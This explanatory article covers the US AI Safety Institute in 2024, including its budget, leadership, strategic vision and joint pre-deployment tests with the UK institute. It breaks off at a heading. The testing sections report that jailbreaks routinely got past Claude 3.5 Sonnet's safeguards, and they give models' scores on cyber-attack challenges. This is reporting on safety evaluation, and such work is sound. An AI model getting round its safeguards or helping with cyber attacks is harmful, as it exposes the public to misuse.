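# The US AI Safety Institute in Spring 2024: Its Strategic Vision and the Seoul Summit

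## What was the US AI Safety Institute in spring 2024, and who ran it?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small office of the US government that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on making them safer. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. By June 2024 it had a director, a leadership team recruited mostly from outside NIST, a presence near San Francisco, a published strategy and at most $10 million a year to spend. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would turn AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisers that month that CAISI would stay within NIST.

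### Origin and legal position

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about AI. The same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced AISI, timing the announcement to coincide with the AI Safety Summit, which the British government opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both attended the summit. In the founding release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the department said that AISI would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers environments in which to study new risks, and work with similar bodies abroad, starting with the UK institute.

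The executive order had already given NIST many tasks with short deadlines. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024), from a session with its outside advisory committee, lists guidelines on evaluation, safety and cybersecurity; a test environment for AI systems; and work on technical standards in the US and abroad. Most of this was due on 26 July 2024 and the rest by January 2025. AISI took on much of the work, and its first director said on her appointment that the order's tasks would come first.

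NIST was an unusual home for an office concerned with dangerous technology. Founded in 1901, it works mainly on measurement and does not regulate. It keeps the country's primary standards for units such as the kilogram, performs about 14,000 calibrations a year and has more than 400 technical staff on standards committees. Elham Tabassi, who led much of its AI work, said "We don't do any certifications" in the Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), and explained that the agency develops guidelines and runs evaluations with whoever wants to take part.

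She gave face recognition as an example of how this can still change a technology. In NIST's first evaluations, the algorithms failed whenever a person was not looking straight at the camera. Once NIST had measured the failure, developers knew what to work on and fixed it.

That method depends on developers wanting to fix the problem. AISI could not order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Its access to unreleased models came from voluntary agreements, which it later reached with OpenAI and Anthropic. These powers did not fully match the institute's ambitions. According to the minutes, its director told the advisory committee in June 2024 that AISI planned to ensure that developers did not deploy advanced models with dangerous capabilities. She then described testing the models and giving developers feedback before release, but developers could decide whether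 to act on it.

AISI also had a weak legal basis, because no act of Congress set it up. The Commerce Department created it at the president's direction, and Congress only allowed NIST to spend some money on it. A later administration could therefore rename or redirect it without a vote in Congress. But the institute did not depend on the executive order alone. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) pointed out the following month that this did not abolish AISI.

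### What the institute tested, and with whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. NIST calls the methods for examining such a system TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Testing and evaluation establish what a system does and how well. Verification checks the system against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Verification and validation are difficult for a model that will answer almost any question, because nobody has written a full set of requirements for it. In June 2024, AISI's director acknowledged that how to define and evaluate the risks was still an open question.

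Red-teaming means having experts try to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, announced that spring, has three levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. A model can do well on a fixed set of questions and still produce a harmful answer for someone who keeps rewording the request, and neither result is strong evidence of what happens when ordinary people use the system for ordinary purposes. Pre-deployment testing is any kind of testing done before a developer releases a model, while there is still time to change it.

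AISI got outside advice from the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of companies, universities and civil society organisations. It had more than 200 members when it started on 8 February 2024, according to the government's release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. Tabassi put the number at around 270 in May, and there were more than 280 in June, according to NIST's minutes. The members ranged from the largest technology companies to small toolmakers and specialists in health care and finance. Their five working groups covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluation, red-teaming, and safety and security.

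The Consortium mattered more than an advisory body usually would because AISI had so few staff. Tabassi said that NIST used public comment and the Consortium to stretch its capacity, and by June the working groups had commented on several of the documents that the executive order required. Through the Consortium, companies whose models AISI hoped to test were also helping to shape the guidance on testing. NIST has always worked with industry in this way, and it publishes the list of Consortium members.

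### The money

AISI was first funded with money taken from other NIST research. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides for the June meeting of the advisory committee, Congress had cut funding for NIST's research programmes by $33 million, from $890 million in fiscal year 2023 to $857 million in fiscal 2024. NIST was to move up to $10 million, or a little over 1 per cent, of the reduced budget to AISI.

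The account that pays for this research did grow, from $953 million to $1,080 million, but only because "community projects" rose from $62.5 million to almost $223 million. Members of Congress choose these local projects, and the money passes through NIST to other recipients.

For fiscal 2025 the administration wanted far more. In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, asked for $50 million to carry out the executive order and build up AISI in her testimony to the House Science Committee, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*. Szakal's slides show $47.7 million of that as an increase. (The minutes of the June meeting mistakenly give $41.7 million.) An increase of $47.7 million implies an existing base of only $2.3 million, so the budget office had apparently not counted the $10 million moved to AISI in 2024 as a permanent part of NIST's AI funding. The request covered NIST's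 AI research, testing and guidance in general, and AISI would have received some part of it.

Locascio told the same hearing that the 2024 budget had forced her to freeze hiring at NIST, take fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and trim some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that new duties might draw attention away from the core programmes of an agency with resources "spread exceptionally thin".

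Lucas had a point. Three weeks later NIST's chief metrologist, James Olthoff, told the advisory committee that the time NIST took to calibrate customers' instruments had doubled in five years, and that 60 per cent of the calibration staff were old enough to retire. AISI did not cause this decline, which began well before it existed, but the decline gave scientists elsewhere in the agency reason to scrutinize a new office paid for out of their budget.

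On 23 April 2024, before the hearing, five groups, including the Federation of American Scientists (2024), sent congressional appropriators a letter supporting the request, with more than 80 signatories. They asked for the full increase, rounded to $48 million, and warned that the recent cuts put responsible AI development at risk. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed, but Google, Meta and Anthropic did not. Other signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the consumer group Public Citizen to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

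Despite the letter, Congress passed no new budget for fiscal 2025 and instead extended the 2024 arrangement to the end of September 2025. That let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, as Public Knowledge (2025) and its allies noted in a second letter, which again asked for $47.7 million. Anthropic signed the second letter. The office still had $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

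### The leadership team

Raimondo filled the top posts in two rounds. On 7 February 2024 she named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly would manage the institute and coordinate its work with the rest of government. She was a lawyer from the White House National Economic Council, where she had worked on financial regulation and technology policy and helped write the executive order that AISI was now to carry out. Tabassi would lead the technical programmes. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and had led work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

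Five more appointments followed on 16 April, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*:

- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, was to design and run tests of frontier models, above all for capabilities that bear on national security, and to advise on reducing the risks that the tests revealed. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.
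- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to the public. An anthropologist by training, he ran the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California and had managed research programmes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, was to run daily operations. She came from another Commerce agency, the Economic Development Administration, where she had managed the internal operations of an organisation of 300 people.
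- Rob Reich, senior adviser, was to bring in the views of civil society organisations. He was a political scientist at Stanford University, on leave, and had written several books on technology, ethics and policy.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, was to deal with similar institutes in other countries. He had been deputy director of the White House office that coordinates federal AI policy, and before that had worked at NIST on the risk framework.

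Only one of the seven, Tabassi, had made her career at NIST. Kelly and Latonero came from the White House, and Christiano was the only one whose official biography included work at a company developing frontier models. Most of the jobs involved running the institute, explaining it or dealing with other organisations. That makes sense for a body that needed voluntary cooperation from companies and foreign governments, but it left the testing of models heavily dependent on Tabassi and Christiano. Their duties overlapped, because Tabassi's also included evaluations of large language models. She knew how NIST measures things, and Christiano knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, a field that was only a few years old.

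Tabassi was already NIST's chief AI advisor when Raimondo appointed her to AISI in February, and her host at the interview on 7 May introduced her with both titles. The agenda for the advisory committee's meeting on 11 June listed her only as chief AI advisor, and she spoke there mainly about NIST's wider AI work while Kelly presented the institute. It is not clear when Tabassi formally gave up her AISI title.

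The institute also opened an office in the San Francisco area, away from NIST's main campuses in Maryland and Colorado. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* mentioned the opening in passing on 21 May 2024 as a recent step. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and many of the engineers a testing body would want to hire live there.

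### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. At least two anonymous sources told the site that the choice had come directly from Raimondo. One of them said the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone.

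The main complaint concerned his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and to its offshoot longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Many people in both movements consider an AI-caused catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Critics say this focus draws attention away from harms that can already be measured, such as bias, misinformation and weak cybersecurity. According to the report, NIST employees feared that someone with these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

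Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already written to NIST in December 2023 to complain that it was not being open about planned research grants connected with AISI. Much of the concern was about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat also linked to effective altruism.

It is unclear how much of a revolt there was. VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge of the situation, which does not necessarily mean that they worked at NIST. It did not say how many people had threatened to leave, produced no letter, named no complainant, and had not yet heard back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. It is easier to believe that some NIST scientists were uneasy. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who defended Christiano in the same article, said he understood the apprehension, since NIST was used to closely grounded measurement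 and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

Kaushik defended hiring Christiano on the grounds that the executive order directed NIST to look at particular dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. He also thought the quick hire was worth celebrating, given the order's deadlines. But if prominent NIST scientists really were going to quit, he hoped Raimondo would weigh what she stood to lose and reconsider.

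Christiano's experience in testing what AI models can do supports the description "extremely qualified". He had started one of the first projects to test frontier models from outside the companies that make them, which later became the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. His degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and nothing in his official biography suggests expertise in pathogens or nuclear materials. Testing whether a chatbot would help somebody build a weapon requires both weapons specialists and people who can get the most out of the model. AISI could borrow weapons specialists from other parts of the government, but skilled model testers were scarce in 2024, and few of them worked for the government.

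Doubts about Christiano's objectivity came up again when Raimondo confirmed his appointment in April. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called him a former AI "doomer", and that he had mentioned 50/50 odds when a podcast host asked him the year before about the chance of AI ending in doom. Someone who thinks disaster is that likely might read too much into an ambiguous test result, but he also has good reason to want accurate tests. NIST usually guards against a scientist's bias by publishing the method so that others can repeat the measurement. That protection is weaker for tests of national security capabilities, where some details have to stay secret, so the worry had some basis. Oddly, though, the reported complaints were about his philosophy and not about his former employer, whose models AISI would soon be testing.

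No resignation over the appointment seems ever to have become public.

### Departures

The team lasted less than a year in its original form. Tabassi left NIST for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which announced her appointment on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office (Brookings, 2025). Kelly left on 5 February, almost exactly a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Locascio had also left by then. The other departures are harder to date. Christiano's NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, lists him as head of AI safety under the institute's old name and gives no end date, and there was no comparable announcement for Russell, Campbell, Reich or Latonero.

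Their successors have had even shorter terms. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge. In November 2026 the office, by then renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent head.

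## What did the strategic vision of May 2024 commit the institute to?

Raimondo released AISI's strategic vision, *Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals*, on 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened. The institute's leadership team had been in place for five weeks. In the document, AISI explained why it thought AI safety mattered and what stood in the way. It planned to carry out research, test advanced models before their release, publish methods and guidelines, and help build an international network of similar bodies, but it set no dates for any of this.

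### Two principles and five gaps

AISI started from two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The U.S. Department of Commerce repeated both in its press release. The first principle is nearly true by definition, since few people would call a system beneficial if it did great harm. It was still politically useful, because it let a department that exists to promote business present a safety office as part of that job.

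The appeal to science is easier to dispute. It implies that the way to make AI safer is to understand and measure it better, and not, for example, to make developers liable for harm or to limit what they may build. That is a natural view for a measurement agency. It also fits the five gaps that AISI said it wanted to fill:

- The field had no agreed definitions or measures of safety for frontier models, so two testers could both call a model "safe" and mean different things.
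- Methods of testing and validation were immature.
- Developers had few mitigations (protections such as filters, or training a model to refuse) that they could prove worked.
- Researchers did not understand well how a model's design shapes its behaviour.
- Companies, agencies and governments did too little to coordinate their safety work.

The gaps make each other worse, because nobody can build a good test for a property that nobody has defined, and without a good test a developer cannot show that a protection works. Kelly illustrated the gap in understanding in an interview on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She said that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs, and that new capabilities kept surprising them (transcript, CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

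The five gaps do not include a lack of legal authority or a conflict between safety and a company's commercial interests. Kelly did not seem to regard such a conflict as the main problem. She told CSIS that industry "has a real incentive to get this right" because a serious failure could hold back innovation. But a company racing a rival might know exactly what its model can do and release it anyway, and better science would not prevent that.

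Some of AISI's doubters also thought that the science was weak. In a letter to NIST in December 2023, members of the House Science Committee complained that research on world-ending AI risks was "often self-referential" and that expert criticism had not improved it. In March 2024, 21 civil society groups quoted the complaint with approval in an open letter to Raimondo, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, published as *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future begins with how we address algorithmic harms now* (2024). AISI took the weakness as a reason to do more research on advanced AI, while the 21 groups took it as a reason to concentrate on harms that people could already measure.

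### From safety to innovation

AISI justified its work in one sentence: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The line caught on. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* quoted it on the document's release, and Kelly gave it a slide of its own in June, under the heading "our belief". She used it again at CSIS, when her host, Gregory Allen, asked what she would say to people who thought that being safe meant slowing AI down. It combines three claims:

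- People trust AI systems more when the systems are safer.
- People and companies use AI more when they trust it more.
- Wider use of AI speeds up innovation.

All three are empirical, and any of them could turn out to be false, so "belief" was an accurate label. The argument also assumes that faster innovation is good, and it doesn't account for the time testing takes, which can delay a release. Safety work will speed up innovation overall only if the gain from greater trust is larger than the delay.

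Safety can lead to trust only if people can tell that a model is safe. Customers cannot inspect a model, so they have to rely on experience, reputation or somebody else's tests. Allen suggested that a bank's chief technology officer could read AISI's guidance and ask Google or Microsoft to show that they were following it. Kelly agreed. This depends on the institute publishing its work, which its successor had stopped doing by November 2026, according to ABC News.

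The link between trust and use has the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and their colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half were unwilling to trust AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent used it regularly and on purpose. If both figures describe the same people, at least 16 per cent used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

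Software developers followed the same trend. In a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers by the programming site Stack Overflow, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76 to 84 per cent in a year, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*. Their trust in the tools' output fell over the same period, according to Stack Overflow's own summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

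Trust may matter more when mistakes are serious. In the same survey, 76 per cent of developers did not plan to use AI to deploy or monitor software, and 69 per cent did not plan to use it for project planning, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. They were much more open to using it to search the web or write documentation. This gives AISI's argument some support, but not very strong support, because many developers may have avoided AI for the riskier tasks only because the tools were not good enough yet. Only 4.4 per cent thought the tools handled complex tasks very well.

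The developers in these surveys mostly doubted whether the output was correct. A test showing that a model will not help somebody make a chemical weapon does not address that doubt. AISI's reasoning therefore supports testing reliability more than testing for national security risks, which Kelly wanted to do first. Her separate, simpler argument for those tests was that protecting the public from such risks is a core function of government.

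Kelly offered no figures at CSIS for the last link, from use to innovation. The link is plausible, since customers pay for further development and users discover faults, but heavy use of a few products could also entrench the companies that sell them. Her point about serious failures is stronger because it does not depend on ordinary users' trust. One disaster might turn the public or Congress against the whole technology. She mentioned aircraft as a field in which American leadership in safety had helped innovation, but acknowledged that aircraft makers have to meet requirements, while AISI could only offer guidance.

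The argument had defenders in business as well as government. On 29 July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that 50 groups had signed a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to give AISI a basis in law. The federation's partners were Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signatories wrote that many businesses had refrained from adopting AI, partly because of "concerns regarding implementation risks", and that voluntary standards would help. The federation added that such standards mattered most for organisations outside the technology industry, which could not afford to develop their own tests. The argument is sensible, but it concerns the risks to a business that installs AI, and technology companies had their own reasons to prefer voluntary standards to binding ones.

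### The three goals

AISI divided its plans into three goals. The first was to advance the science of AI safety, through technical research and through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) of advanced models before deployment. One example of the research, from Kelly's June slides, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. According to Nextgov, AISI also wanted the national laboratories and other federal agencies to take part.

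AISI's next goal was to "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate" the practices of AI safety, which meant publishing metrics, testing protocols and mitigation guidelines. Testers follow a protocol so that others can repeat their evaluations, and developers use mitigation guidelines to address the risks that those evaluations reveal.

The remaining goal was to support institutions, communities and coordination. AISI wanted developers and independent evaluators to use its methods, and governments to work together through an international network. Because it was too small to test every important model itself, much of its influence would have to come from tests that others ran.

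Allen thought it unusual for one government body to combine these jobs. He associated basic research with the National Science Foundation and testing with agencies such as the one responsible for road safety. Kelly replied that research, testing and guidance had to inform each other because the technology was changing quickly. She said an agency normally issues guidance and considers the job done, but AISI would have to keep revising its guidance.

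A hypothetical test shows how the goals fit together. Suppose a company gives AISI access to an unreleased model that writes code much better than its predecessor. AISI's staff, helped by cyber specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies, ask the model to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. They might also use A/B testing, which Nextgov lists among the methods in the strategic vision, to compare what people can do with and without the model. Red-teamers then try to get round the model's refusals.

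If AISI finds that the model would give attackers real help, it tells the company. The company might train the model to refuse more reliably, screen users' requests or restrict access, and AISI would then test the model again to see whether the change worked.

AISI could then turn this experience into a guideline on which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to test a safeguard, leaving out anything that would help a criminal. Other companies, independent evaluators and institutes abroad could follow the same procedure, so a result from Tokyo would be comparable with one from San Francisco. If someone in Tokyo found a kind of attack that the procedure missed, AISI's researchers could then study it.

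AISI's plan did not specify how much help to an attacker would be too much, and the company in this example would still be free to release the model unchanged.

### How firm were the commitments?

The commitments were not very firm. AISI wrote mostly about what it "intends" to do and what its projects "may" achieve. For example, according to Nextgov, it wrote that its projects "may contribute" to work that would inform major legislation or policy on AI safety. The document had no budgets, risk thresholds or duties for developers.

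Much of this follows from AISI's position. It had a small budget and no regulatory power, so it could hardly promise a large testing programme or impose duties on anyone. The executive order had already set deadlines for some of the guidance. But AISI needed no extra money or legal power to say which test results it would consider alarming, and outsiders could have held both the institute and the companies to such a threshold. Given the gaps it had just listed, AISI might not have been able to justify one scientifically in May 2024.

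Kelly later told CSIS how AISI would choose which models to examine. The executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as were used to train the leading models then on sale. AISI would look for a substantial increase in capabilities and would not limit itself to models of that size, because smaller and more efficient ones were also improving. That is a reasonable way to decide what to test, but it does not settle what should happen after a bad result.

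AISI was firmest in describing itself as the government's main point of contact with AI developers for safety testing. It claimed this role even though several other agencies also had expertise and an interest in testing. Companies would find one contact easier to deal with than several, and the role made it easier for AISI to draw on other agencies' specialists.

President Biden made the role official in his national security memorandum of October 2024 (published by the American Presidency Project), which named AISI the "primary" government contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The memorandum also supplied some of the detail that the strategic vision lacked. Within 180 days, AISI was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, issue guidance on managing risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks. Within 270 days, and every year after that,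 it was to report its findings to the president.

But the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. The Department of Energy, not AISI, would lead testing for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests of what models could do in cyber attacks.

Developers' cooperation was a little less certain than it sounded in July 2024, when Kelly said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with AISI on tests. She was referring to promises that companies had made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* later announced formal agreements with only two of the developers.

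### Present harms and national security

Under the strategic vision, AISI was to work on safety "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. This summary of the mission comes from *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), by the American National Standards Institute, the private organisation that coordinates voluntary standards in the US. The vision covered harms that people were already suffering as well as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human oversight over AI systems.

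Three weeks later, on 11 June, Kelly gave NIST's advisory committee a talk with a different emphasis. Her slides are in the same file as those of Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. Her version of the mission was to advance the science of AI safety and its adoption, and it did not mention a spectrum of risks or individual rights. She said AISI's testing would focus at first on capabilities that could threaten national security.

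The first discussion topic in NIST's minutes of the committee meeting is how AISI distinguished between general AI safety and national security concerns. The minutes do not include Kelly's answer.

At CSIS in July she explained part of the reasoning. She said existing regulators already had the authority to act when a lender or an employer used AI to make a decision, while AISI would concentrate on the underlying frontier models, which were new and changing quickly. Bias in lending or hiring was now mostly left to those regulators. AISI would still test for "a range of risks", she said, and its draft guidance on misuse covered fabricated images and other synthetic content as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

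This was a defensible choice given how little money the institute had. The US had agencies for discrimination and consumer protection, but nobody else whose main job was to find out whether a new model could help with a cyber attack. The weakness in Kelly's answer is that regulators with legal authority still need good tests, for example to measure whether a lending system discriminates, and developing tests was what NIST did best.

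Biden's October memorandum kept both concerns but did not treat them equally. AISI's testing was to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate", whereas AISI was required to test two models within 180 days for capabilities that might threaten national security, such as the ability to help with cyber attacks and weapons or to carry out malicious acts autonomously.

### Reactions from outside

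The 21 groups that wrote to Raimondo in March had anticipated this. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, Mozilla and several labour organisations, and some were members of AISI's own Consortium. They accepted that new risks deserved some attention, but did not want NIST to neglect biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits or wrongful arrests. Their best argument was that methods for finding, measuring and correcting today's harms would also be useful against future ones.

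Testing before release, monitoring afterwards and reporting incidents do help with almost any risk. But auditing a hiring system teaches a tester very little about whether a model can help design a pathogen, and the two jobs need different specialists, so a small office still had to choose which risks to focus on.

On paper, the wide scope of the strategic vision gave these critics much of what they had asked for, but it did not satisfy them for long. On 13 September 2024, AISI's leaders and staff met academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. CDT, Mozilla and the research institute Data & Society, three of the organisations behind the March letter, attended. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants again asked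 AISI to include harms from current uses of AI. They also wanted it to build on the strategic vision by explaining how it would carry out its mission.

Some of their criticism concerned the testing plan. One participant said that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model alone. On this view, a laboratory test can show what a model can do, but not how much harm it will cause in a hospital or a water system. Participants also worried that companies' secrecy about training would limit the quality of AISI's evaluations, and that evaluators might aim at arbitrary benchmarks. They wanted outsiders to be able to learn what developers changed after a test. Others thought AISI paid too much attention to the practices of large companies with closed models, and too little to smaller organisations working on open ones.

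The standards community responded more favorably. ANSI, which coordinates standards, predictably used its headline to highlight the document's recognition of the "importance of standards".

A later Tech Policy Press article, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, traced the narrowing of AISI's interests to the Consortium, where the Society and Technology working group became the Safety & Security group. The article called this an early sign of the conflict between AI safety work and attention to harms affecting the public, and complained that CAISI had since made innovation its only priority. AISI had defended safety as a means to innovation, so officials who thought they could get innovation without safety had less reason to keep the safety work.

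## What testing and guidance followed from the plan?

By the end of June 2024, AISI had published its strategy but no test results and no technical guidance of its own. Most of NIST's AI output that spring came from other staff, who were carrying out tasks from Executive Order 14110. AISI released its first draft guideline in July, reached agreements with two developers in August and published its first test results in November.

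### NIST's drafts and the ARIA programme

Tabassi listed four drafts for NIST's advisory committee in June. NIST had released them for public comment on 29 April:

- A generative AI profile applied the AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covered about a dozen risks, from invented facts to help with biological weapons, and suggested more than 400 actions for managing them.
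- A companion to NIST's guide on secure software dealt with problems peculiar to AI, such as attackers who tamper with training data.
- A report on synthetic content reviewed ways to show where an image or recording came from, such as watermarks, and ways to detect fakes.
- A plan for work on standards described how the US would cooperate with other countries on technical rules for AI.

NIST finished three of the four documents on 26 July and the report on synthetic content in November. The final profile had about 200 suggested actions, half as many as the draft. The shorter list was an improvement, since few organisations would work through 400 actions, but all of them remained voluntary.

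NIST announced its three-level programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on 28 May, a week after AISI published its strategic vision. At the first level, staff check whether an application does what its developer claims. The second level is red-teaming and the third is field testing.

The pilot used harmless stand-ins for dangerous situations. In one scenario, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which tests whether a system can keep information from people who should not have it. Such scenarios let many people take part without handling real secrets, but a system that withholds spoilers might still reveal how to make a toxin.

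ARIA was part of NIST's wider AI programme. Reva Schwartz led it with a team of about a dozen, including some outside associates and students. AISI planned to test the most capable models directly, for abilities that few ordinary users would look for. ARIA was closer to the view of one participant at the Princeton meeting in September, who argued that safety depends on how people use a model.

Kelly's slides for the June committee meeting divided AISI's own plan into testing, guidance and research. Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety*, which reports a talk she gave at an Amazon conference on 26 June, lists "tools" instead of research, and "interoperability" of models where the slides have interpretability. It also mentions a pilot project on "workload suspension" that is not in the slides, which are the safer source where the two differ. At the conference, Kelly said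 that testing frontier models before deployment was "going to be" an entirely new government capacity, so this testing was still largely a plan.

### How a voluntary test works

In a voluntary pre-deployment test, testers give an unreleased model tasks to complete, often with tools such as a command line, and give older models the same tasks. They compare the results because a model that solves a third of a set of hacking puzzles is alarming only if people could not already get the same help elsewhere.

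The testers then report to the developer, who decides what to do about the findings. A poor score is hard to interpret because the model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools in the days they had. A test can therefore provide stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

The UK institute tested a model before AISI did. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with AISI under a memorandum the two governments had signed in April. Anthropic mentioned the test when it launched the model but gave no results.

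On 29 August AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give AISI access to its major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. AISI planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

### The joint tests of late 2024

AISI's first published results came from testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK institute. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

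In biology, the model scored below human experts on most kinds of research questions but above them on questions about manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Giving it specialist software raised its scores considerably. This is a reason to test models with such tools, because a serious attacker would use them too.

To test the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, AISI used 40 publicly available challenges in which a model has to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. The upgraded model solved 13 (32.5 per cent) and o1-preview solved 14 (35 per cent), so the difference means very little. The ranking changed on the UK institute's own set of 47 challenges, where the upgraded model solved 36 per cent of those at "apprentice" level and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent.

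The new model showed a clearer gain in AI development. AISI asked the models to improve other machine-learning systems and scored the results on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 100 meant the best that humans had achieved. The new model averaged 57 and its best rival 48.

The most worrying result was that the model's safeguards failed against most of the published jailbreaks AISI tried. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The UK institute, which added jailbreaks of its own, also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes tested particular versions of the safeguards, so the results do not show how well Anthropic's complete system would have protected the public. Other companies' models had the same weakness at the time. Anthropic still released the model, as it was entitled to do.

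The second joint test, published on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. It left out safeguards and kept the other three subjects. o1 solved 18 of AISI's 40 cyber challenges (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. In biology and AI development, o1 did about as well as the best earlier models.

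AISI and the UK institute called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement that a model was safe to release. They did not say in either report what the developer had changed as a result, although participants at the Princeton meeting had wanted outsiders to be able to find this out.

Biden's October memorandum told AISI to seek to test two frontier models within 180 days. AISI published results for two within eight weeks, although Anthropic had released one of them, the new Sonnet, two days before Biden signed. That was quick for an office with $10 million a year. The test results are now only of historical interest. In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a publicly downloadable Chinese model could build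 complete cyber exploits on its own.

### The guideline on misuse

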